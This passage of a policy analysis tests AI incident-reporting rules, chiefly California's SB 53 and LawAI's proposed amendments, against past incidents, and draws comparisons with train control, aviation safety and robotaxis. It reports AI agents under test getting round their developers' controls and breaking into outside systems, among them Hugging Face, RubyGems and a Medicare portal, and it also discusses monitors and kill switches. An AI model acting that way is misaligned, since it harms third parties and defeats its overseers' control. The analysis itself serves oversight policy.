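OpenAI has somewhat better evidence about safeguards that its customers already had. It reran the hacking evaluation with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software, and found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The technical report describes similar experiments with OpenAI's coding product as preliminary. Although OpenAI designed the new measurement after the incident, it had not created the safeguards to pass it.

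To test the monitors properly, OpenAI would run two fixed versions, the one from early July and the current one, on a large number of ordinary evaluations and on incidents that its engineers had not studied, preferably including some from other companies. The July version's results would show whether the failure was mainly one of coverage, in which case switching on an existing monitor would have helped. The current version's results would show what OpenAI has gained since.

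### The accidents that train control would have prevented

For half a century, the NTSB, which investigated the Tempe crash, has been judging that positive train control (PTC) could have prevented certain accidents. PTC calculates a train's stopping distance, warns the driver of a coming violation, and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. The driver cannot cancel the braking, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026).

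The first accident on the NTSB's list is a 1969 collision between two commuter trains in Darien, Connecticut, that killed four people. The NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019) put the total at more than 150 accidents and almost 300 deaths over 50 years. In 2008, after a collision in Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people, Congress required railways to install positive train control (PTC) on their busier and more dangerous lines.

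These verdicts are easier to defend than most verdicts on AI rules. If a train passes a stop signal and hits another, an investigator can calculate where the brakes would have come on and whether the train would have stopped, without guessing what people would have done, such as whether a manager would have read an email. But a "preventable" verdict assumes that PTC was installed and working, and getting it to that point took much longer than Congress intended.

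The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* gives the 2008 law's original deadline as the end of 2015. Congress moved it to the end of 2018, with extensions to 2020 for railways that had made enough progress. Sumwalt (2018), then chairman of the NTSB, told Congress that 22 preventable accidents had occurred since the law passed, killing 29 people and injuring more than 500. An analyst who assumed full compliance with the law would have rated all 22 "prevented", even though they happened after it passed.

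The verdicts also could not settle whether PTC was worth buying. The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates rail safety, had declined to require it in 2005 because the costs far outweighed the safety benefits. An advisory committee that reviewed 12 years of preventable accidents had reached a similar conclusion, according to Resor, Smith and Patel, in *Positive Train Control*. Once Congress had made the decision, the regulator estimated the effects of the 2010 rule that put it into practice. GAO's *Department of Transportation, Federal Railroad Administration* (2010) lists them:

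| Estimate over 20 years | Future amounts discounted at 3% a year | Discounted at 7% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $13.2 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Benefit | $674 million | $440 million |

The forecast cost was about 20 times the benefit. Both the NTSB and the regulator could be right, because the NTSB asked whether PTC would have stopped particular accidents and the regulator asked what stopping them was worth. Resor and colleagues cite a far more optimistic estimate of the benefits, $2.2 billion to $3.8 billion a year. The business savings they discuss for railways and shippers help explain the gap, but have little to do with whether a "preventable" verdict is correct.

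Insurance Journal (2024) puts the cost of designing and completing the system at roughly $15 billion. This exceeds even the higher forecast, which was supposed to include 20 years of maintenance, though the discounting makes an exact comparison difficult.

### What happened after the railways installed it

The railways met the deadline at the end of 2020. The last of the 154 accidents on the NTSB's list happened in Carey, Ohio, in 2019 (NTSB, 2021). Sumwalt's figures imply about 2.2 preventable accidents a year, or roughly 13 from 2021 to the end of 2026 without PTC. If the verdicts were right, equipped lines should have had almost none. Counting these accidents on each line would directly test the forecast.

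Published accident rates are a weaker test. *Rail Safety and Opportunities for Progress* credits PTC with helping to reduce the most catastrophic accidents, and reports that the overall rate of train accidents has fallen 31 per cent since 2005. But the railways finished installing PTC only at the end of 2020, and the overall rate includes many accidents that PTC cannot affect. Several of the best-known accidents since then were of this kind. An Amtrak train derailed on defective track in Montana in 2021, another hit a lorry at a crossing in Missouri in 2022, and an overheated wheel bearing derailed a freight train carrying toxic chemicals in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023.

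In March 2024, near Easton, Pennsylvania, a Norfolk Southern freight train ran into the back of a stopped one, and a third train then hit the derailed wagons. The signal had allowed the moving train to proceed at restricted speed, ready to stop for anything ahead. The train was going 13 mph and had no stop signal, so positive train control (PTC) did not brake it. Someone working from a summary would miss these details and call the collision preventable, because PTC is supposed to prevent collisions between trains.

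Trains often enter occupied sections of track at restricted speed, according to the NTSB. Stephens (2025), in *NTSB report on NS rear-end collision urges FRA to finish research*, reports that the board blamed the driver's failure to follow the speed rules and found that the lack of positive train control (PTC) protection contributed. Analysts of AI rules are wrong to assume that "human oversight" or "monitoring" would stop everything those words might suggest. They need to check what the particular safeguard responds to.

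### Aviation, robotaxis and a brake light

US airlines offer a more systematic example. In 1997, after the ValuJet and TWA 800 crashes, a White House commission set a goal of cutting the rate of fatal airline accidents by 80 per cent within ten years. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and regulators formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to work out how to meet it.

The team's analysts went through past accidents and scored possible measures from 0 to 6 on three questions: how strongly the measure would have acted against the accident's causes if it had worked perfectly, how confident they were that it would work that way in practice, and how likely the same causes were to recur. They then multiplied the first score by the other two, each divided by 6. A measure that scored 5, 4 and 3 would get 5 × 4/6 × 3/6, or about 1.7 out of 6, despite its high first score.

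This design deals with two common faults in tests of AI rules. It separates a measure's ideal effect from its likely one and gives little credit for preventing an accident that probably won't happen again. But the experts who gave the scores knew about the crashes, so the design could not remove hindsight bias.

The team later reported that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight had fallen by 83 per cent in about a decade. That fits the forecast well, but it doesn't prove that the chosen measures caused the fall. The commission had set its goal after an unusually bad year, so some improvement was likely anyway, and airlines were replacing older aircraft. Fatal crashes are now so rare that a single one can change the result. After a crash near Buffalo in 2009, US airlines had no comparable disaster until January 2025, when a regional jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington,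 killing 67 people. With so few accidents to learn from, the team now relies more on flight data and reports of near misses.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, used simulation instead of expert scores. Scanlon and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided all 52 crashes in which it replaced the driver who had started the crash. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 32 of 39 crashes and made four less severe. The other three, in which another vehicle hit the simulated Waymo from behind, were unchanged.

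The perfect score is not very surprising, because a car that obeys speed limits and stops at red lights will avoid starting many of the crashes that reckless or drunk drivers do. The bigger limitation is that a sample of human crashes cannot contain the new kinds of crash that a robotaxi might cause. For example, reconstructions of past human crashes would probably not have predicted what happened in San Francisco in October 2023, when a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a rival company. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

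Waymo's later record is broadly in line with its forecast. Company researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel, up to January 2025, with human benchmarks and found 85 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, with a wide margin of error. They could not yet check the forecast for deaths alone, because American drivers have roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles and would be expected to have fewer than one over that distance.

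A much simpler device, the third brake light, had a worse result. New cars in the United States have had one since the 1986 model year, mounted in the centre above the other two. The vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, had good evidence for requiring it. In trials with taxis and company cars, the extra light had roughly halved rear-end crashes in which the car in front was braking. From this, NHTSA expected about 35 per cent fewer rear-end crashes overall.

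Kahane and Hertz measured the actual effect for NHTSA in 1998. The light reduced rear-end crashes by 8.5 per cent in 1987, and by 4.3 per cent in each year from 1989 onwards. The most likely explanation is that drivers noticed it when it was new and then got used to it. It was still worth having because it costs very little. But the forecast was about eight times the later figure, even though it came from controlled trials, which are far better evidence than an analyst's estimate. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, stayed much closer to its early results, perhaps because it doesn't need to catch anyone's attention.

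Many AI rules are more like the brake light than stability control. Warnings to users, human review and incident reports all depend on people continuing to pay attention. An analyst with evidence from the first months of such a rule should expect its effect to shrink.

### Why these forecasts are easier

Transport investigators can usually get access to the wreckage, recordings and witnesses, while someone analysing an AI incident often has only a company's account. Transport investigators also publish their findings in the same format for minor and famous operators.

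Transport technology also changes more slowly than AI. A freight train needs about the same distance to stop as it did ten years ago, so an accident from 2010 is still useful evidence about the risk of accidents in 2026. The models in the Hugging Face breach got around controls that might well have contained earlier models. A rule that would have prevented an incident in 2024 may not prevent the same kind of incident with today's models.

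Transport agencies track exposure, the amount of activity that could have led to an accident, by counting train-miles, flights and vehicle-miles. When accidents fall, they can check whether people travelled less. There is no public count of the hours AI agents work or the tasks they attempt. If incidents double while use triples, the risk per task has fallen by a third, but an analyst with only the incident count would conclude that safety had got worse.

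With all these advantages, the forecasts for PTC, airlines and Waymo seem to have been roughly right about the direction of the effect, and the brake light forecast was badly wrong about its size. A verdict on an AI rule usually deserves less confidence than any of these forecasts did.

### Checks that AI analysts can borrow

Four checks reduce the problem, and none of them needs a transport agency's budget.

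The most useful safeguard against hindsight bias is to hide the outcome from the coders. One person prepares a file containing only material written before the decision, and another judges what the rule would have required and what a test would have found. For the Dutch benefits scandal, the file might end in 2013 and include the model's list of inputs and the law on repayments. The coder would not learn that the cabinet later resigned. This won't work for famous cases unless the preparer disguises them, and even then a well-informed coder may recognise them. A language model whose training ended before the incident could act as a second coder, as long as nothing in the file was written after the incident.

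The preparer should mix in harmless cases, meaning similar systems with similar warning signs that hurt nobody. If every file describes a disaster, coders will soon work that out, even when the outcome is hidden. If a coder would have stopped eight of ten harmful systems but also eight of ten harmless ones, the result shows very little. Harmless cases are harder to find than incidents because they rarely make the news. Public registers of government algorithms are a reasonable place to start, and companies could supply old evaluation runs.

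Holding back some incidents guards against the problem with OpenAI's replay. Whoever drafts a rule or designs a monitor works only with incidents up to a certain date, and someone else tests the result on later ones. The later incidents should have different causes from the earlier ones. Irregular's customers made several disclosures in 2026 about one underlying issue, so drafting a rule on half of those disclosures and testing it on the other half would prove almost nothing. The test set can be used only once, because if the drafter sees the result, changes the wording and tries again, the rule has been fitted to the test.

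Last, analysts can write their verdicts before the next incident happens. The EU case suits this because the Commission has confirmed to journalists whether it received reports about particular OpenAI incidents. An analyst could record today a 70 per cent chance that the next publicly known escape by a model under test, with nobody hurt, will lead to a formal report to the AI Office. The forecast can then be graded with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting a report as 1 and no report as 0. The score would be 0.09 if the company reports and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers "50 per cent" gets 0.25, so an analyst whose average over many forecasts is above that has no useful skill at this.

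Forecasts about prevention are harder to score, because an incident that a rule prevents never enters a database. Forecasting the steps that lead to prevention works better. For example, Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028, and an analyst could predict how many of the published audit summaries will identify a serious failure to follow the company's own framework. If none do, and incidents later reveal such failures, analysts should be somewhat less confident in every earlier verdict that relied on auditors finding them.

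## Using the results to judge and redraft rules

After reaching the verdicts, the analyst has to decide whether the rule is good enough, which depends on what the rule is for. SB 53's reporting duty could work perfectly without ever receiving a "prevented" verdict, so it should be judged by whether the right reports would have reached the state, whereas a ban has to stop the harm. The analyst should write down which verdict counts as success before looking at the results, because afterwards it is easy to find a standard that almost any rule meets.

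### Five causes of failure

Most "no effect" verdicts have one of five causes, and a remedy for one usually does nothing for another.

| Cause | Example | What might help | What would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | EU AI Act on Robodebt, whose arithmetic was not AI | Covering simple software too | Higher fines |
| Threshold too high | SB 53 on the Hugging Face breach, which injured nobody | A lower threshold or a different trigger | More inspectors |
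| Duty too late | An Article 55 report on the same breach, due after the attack had ended | A duty that starts at an earlier event | More detailed reports |
| Not obeyed | New York City's hiring law | Inspections, larger penalties | Wider scope |
| Obeyed without effect | EU AI Act on the Dutch repayment demands | A different duty, or a change to benefits law | Stricter enforcement |

If New York City's hiring law had covered twice as many employers, most of the added ones would probably have posted nothing either.

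Suppose an analyst tests a rule on 50 incidents and finds that it would have helped in 10. Of the other 40, 22 were outside the rule's scope and nine fell below a threshold. In three, the duty came too late. In four, the firm would have ignored the rule, and in two it would have obeyed, but the outcome would have been the same. Widening the scope would address the largest group of failures, but the rule could still fail in those 22 incidents for any of the other four reasons. It would have helped in 10 of the 28 incidents it did cover, so a reasonable guess is that it would help in about eight of the 22.

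Some of those 22 may not require a change to the rule. If they are voice-cloning scams, fraud law already forbids them, so an AI safety rule doesn't need to cover them.

The six-step chain gives a rough estimate of how much each repair would help. It gave SB 1047 an estimated 6 per cent chance of preventing the Hugging Face breach, and the weakest steps were scope (0.5, because of the compute threshold) and action (0.4). Removing the threshold would double the estimate to 13 per cent. A power to halt tests would also double it, if that power raised the chance of action to 0.8. The two changes together would raise it to about 26 per cent. Making OpenAI's compliance certain would add less than two percentage points.

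### The harmless systems a rule would have stopped

Testing a rule against past incidents shows how many harms it would have caught, but not how many harmless systems it would also have caught.

Suppose companies release 1,000 AI products in a year, five of which would cause harm, and a new law requires a test before release. The test catches 80 per cent of the harmful products and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest.

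| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Harmless | about 100 | about 895 | 995 |

The test prevents four of the five incidents, or 80 per cent, but about 96 per cent of its flags are wrong. A law that banned every release would prevent all five.

Whether four averted harms justify 100 false alarms depends on what each costs. If the test costs $50,000 per product, the companies spend $50 million on testing. If each false alarm delays a useful product by a month, at a cost of $1 million to the company and its customers, the delays add about $100 million. The rule then pays for itself only if the average harm it stops would have cost more than about $37 million. Halving the false-alarm rate would lower that to $25 million. Delayed benefits are the easiest of these costs to overlook, because nobody files an incident report when a useful product is late. The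 NTSB's verdicts on train control also left out costs.

False alarms do much less harm under a reporting duty than under a rule that blocks releases. If an unnecessary report costs $2,000 in staff time, 100 of them cost $200,000, a fifth of the cost of delaying one product for a month. Legislators can therefore set a much lower threshold for reporting an event than for blocking a release.

The example also leaves out harms that have never happened. After 1,000 releases without a disaster, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the true rate is still three in 1,000. Suppose the real chance is one in 100,000 per release and a disaster would cost $100 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, and a test that caught 80 per cent of such cases would be worth $800 million, more than five times its cost. Any one year would still have a 99 per cent chance of passing without a disaster. But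 if the real chance is one in 10 million, the same test averts only $8 million in expected losses. A clean record is consistent with both rates, so anyone arguing from unprecedented disasters needs other evidence for their numbers.

### California's order

California is redrafting SB 53, largely because of the events of 2026. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). Kuang (2026) notes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier, including the "kill switch".

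The order gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise on four changes:

- independent verification organisations working inside large developers' labs;
- independent checks of the safety documents that developers must file;
- a kill switch for frontier models, which outsiders would test regularly;
- a wider definition of a critical safety incident that takes in loss of control, "covering recently reported incidents from large frontier developers".

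The last item is worded so that any definition that follows the order must cover the recent incidents. Covering them is therefore no evidence that the definition is good.

The recommendations, released on 18 November, would have the state rather than the companies set baseline standards, and would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its successors. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, and that the state would license auditors and might assign them to companies.

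None of this is law yet. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*, reported on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills and that Newsom planned a further order to speed up preparations. The new Legislature sits from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to call a special session.

The most publicised proposal, a kill switch, does badly when tested against the incidents that prompted it. According to Lost Coast Outpost, the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. OpenAI didn't know about the attack on Hugging Face in time to stop it, so it did not refuse to act. The 2026 breach is therefore not evidence for a kill switch. The case for one may be good, but it has to rest on a future emergency in which the company knows and won't act, or in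 which a model resists being turned off.

The 48-hour deadline would not have helped Hugging Face either, since OpenAI went public a day after making the connection.

### What LawAI, GovAI and OpenAI want changed

LawAI's *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, written in response to the order, identifies three defects in SB 53: the thresholds are too high or too vague, the reports contain too little, and the state can share them with too few people. It points out that a developer can limit what the state learns about the risks of internal use by assessing them less thoroughly, because the law requires only a summary of whatever assessments the developer makes.

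LawAI's first priority is the definition of a reportable event. Four kinds of event would become reportable as soon as they happen, whether or not anyone is hurt: tampering with or theft of an unreleased model's weights, a model getting round its developer's controls, a cyberattack by a model acting on its own, and damage to critical infrastructure. Developers would also need reasonable procedures for detecting these events, so that they could not avoid the duty to report by failing to look for them.

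The other amendments, in LawAI's order of priority, would let the Office of Emergency Services add new categories by regulation, cover all of a frontier developer's models regardless of training compute, add near misses, give the state power to compel records and testimony, require quarterly risk reports, and widen sharing. Lawmakers removed models below the compute threshold from SB 53 in 2025 to satisfy opponents who insisted on it, so pointing out the gap will not by itself persuade them.

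GovAI makes seven recommendations, for the EU as well as the states. Four overlap with LawAI's list and cover near misses, events during training and internal use, investigations, and rules on what data developers must keep. GovAI wants the investigations to be independent, which would deal with the biggest weakness in the METR and Redwood inquiry, that OpenAI had to agree to its terms. The other three recommendations are to make tracing an agent to its developer more reliable, to have developers plan fixes and someone check that they make them, and to try out a "safe harbour" that protects companies that report early and candidly.

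Safe harbours work in aviation, but the timing is awkward here because California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents in the same week the recommendations came out. If companies think a frank report will be used against them, they will write shorter ones. But they have less reason to prevent attacks if reporting excuses them from liability. A compromise is to protect the report while leaving the company liable for the conduct it describes.

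OpenAI has asked for a stronger SB 53 too, and Bastians and Herbosch report that the company wants common global standards for incident reporting. A company's support is weak evidence that a rule is adequate. OpenAI already publishes more than SB 53 requires, so a stricter reporting duty might add little to its work and would bind its competitors. But its support does weaken the claim that such a duty is unworkable.

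### The old and new definitions on four cases

The table compares SB 53's current definition with LawAI's on the Hugging Face breach and the three other OpenAI cases tested earlier. The results for SB 53 assume that the models were above its compute threshold, which LawAI's definition does not require.

| Case | Present definition | LawAI's definition | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Probably not reportable | Reportable | Agents got round controls and attacked a company |
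| RubyGems | Probably not reportable | Reportable | Agents escaped, and some of their packages tried to steal users' credentials |
| German wiki | Probably not reportable | Probably reportable | Agents got round controls, if those controls were meant to keep them off the site |
| Medicare portal | Probably not reportable | Very likely reportable | An agent broke into a government system |

The definition does well, but LawAI had the Hugging Face breach in mind when drafting it, so a case that the proposal doesn't mention is a somewhat fairer test. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, when a newspaper asked. LawAI's definition also covers this incident, and the state would have heard about it weeks before the newspaper did.

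LawAI's new definition would also have required a report in late May, when an OpenAI team first saw agents getting around its controls and SB 53 required none. Even with the 15-day deadline, the state would have had that report by mid-June, about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began.

For that report to have protected Hugging Face, the team would have had to recognise the event as reportable (perhaps 0.6), the state would have had to follow it up in time (0.3), OpenAI would have had to pause or change its tests (0.5), and the change would have had to hold (0.6, as in the SB 1047 estimate). Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5 per cent. The amended definition therefore changes the verdict from "no effect" to "reported only" and adds a small chance of prevention.

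### What the new text would miss, and what it would over-report

Suppose a company that has never trained a frontier model adapts a freely downloadable model to manage hospital networks, and the agent shuts down a hospital's records while trying to fix a fault. Neither version of SB 53 would require a report. LawAI's amendment covers all the models of a *frontier developer*, but this company isn't one. In the Act's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), legislators acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be needed.

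Another gap involves testing firms. When agents in a Trajectory Labs test probed Epoch AI's website, the firm running them was not a frontier model developer. The model's developer would have had to report the incident only if it found out about it.

The amendments also would not require anyone to tell the victim, though the state could alert other developers, the federal government and other states. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI took a month to contact Australia about the Medicare portal, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. Filing a report with California would not have fixed the delay or the choice of inbox.

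Over-reporting would come mainly from the category for getting round controls, which has no minimum level of seriousness. Suppose a developer's agents carry out a million internal tasks a month, and in one in 10,000 the agent gets round some restriction, usually a trivial one such as a blocked command. That makes 100 reports a month from one company. If each took two days to assess, they would occupy about ten officials full time, and a serious report might have to wait behind trivial ones. LawAI's proposal also has no stated exception for tests in which researchers want the model to try to escape.

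A better draft might require a report within 48 hours only when a model reaches a system outside the company or tampers with the monitoring of its behaviour, and leave the rest for the quarterly reports. The four cases in the table and the May warning would still qualify, because each involved an outside system or the open internet. But this wording is based on those same cases, so it needs testing on new ones.

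LawAI's category for near misses has the opposite weakness. It covers other events that the developer itself thinks are important to public safety. This avoids arguments about what the law means, but a company that does the minimum to comply will seldom put that opinion in writing.

### Should legislators work from incidents at all?

The argument for judging rules against past incidents is that nothing else settled the factual dispute. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 called its concerns hypothetical, and Newsom asked in his veto message for rules grounded in "empirical evidence and science", a request that R Street, a free-market think tank, recalls approvingly. Two years later, nobody has to speculate about whether a model under test would attack an outside company without being told to. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) likewise observe that once-hypothetical risks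 are now documented. Incidents also show how managers behave when a warning arrives, which laboratory tests can't.

The opposing view is that legislators end up with rules fitted to the last failure. California's order comes close to explicitly calling for such rules, and it gave officials 59 days to produce the advice. Public alarm determines the subject of the rules, and a dramatic breakout gets more attention than a benefits system that slowly wrongs thousands of people. Singer and colleagues call the underlying difficulty an evidence dilemma, because a government that acts too early may entrench a policy that doesn't work, but waiting leaves people exposed.

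SB 53 was supposed to ease that dilemma by producing evidence for later laws, so its high reporting threshold is a worse fault than it first appears. According to Fischer and Presta, no AI breakout so far has clearly met the reporting standard in the state laws, so SB 53 did not require evidence about the year's most informative events.

The objection about the last failure is strongest against rules that would do a lot of harm if they were wrong. One bad year is a poor basis for a ban or a licensing scheme, because a few incidents can't be used to estimate the false-alarm rate. It is still a good basis for a wider reporting duty, which imposes little burden and which officials could revise by regulation under LawAI's plan. LawAI's draft is also less closely fitted to 2026 than the order would suggest, since two of its four categories, stolen weights and damaged infrastructure, match none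 of the cases in the table.

### Scenarios, and rules already in force

Those two categories need a different kind of test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose recommendations SB 53 built on, drew on modelling and simulations as well as history. An analyst can more simply write a short account of a hypothetical event and take it through the same six steps. For example, if a foreign state copied an unreleased model's weights and nobody was hurt, SB 53 would not require a report, but LawAI's version would. Testing the law on the four OpenAI cases would not have revealed this gap.

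Drafters can fit scenarios to a rule just as they can incidents, so someone else should write the scenarios, preferably before seeing the rule. Some should be harmless, such as a planned escape test that goes as intended. Even a good set shows only whether the rule's wording covers the events, not how often such events will occur or whether a tired engineer would recognise one.

Evidence about that has to come from rules in force. CalMatters (2025) reported that the Office of Emergency Services will start publishing reports on critical safety incidents in 2027. The public cannot obtain the underlying documents through records requests, and companies may have trade secrets removed even from legislators' copies, but the totals will still be useful. If the state receives no reports in a year when journalists uncover a dozen breakouts, the threshold is too high or companies are ignoring it. If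 it receives 1,000 and follows up five, the threshold is probably too low. Legislators should decide which figures would indicate a problem before the first report arrives.

A better comparison may soon be possible if California widens its definition while New York and Illinois keep theirs, because the same companies would then report to three states under two definitions. Events reported only to California would show what the wider definition adds and how much of that is trivial. Officials would need to compare the reports each state receives, and at present SB 53 only arguably lets California share its reports with other states.
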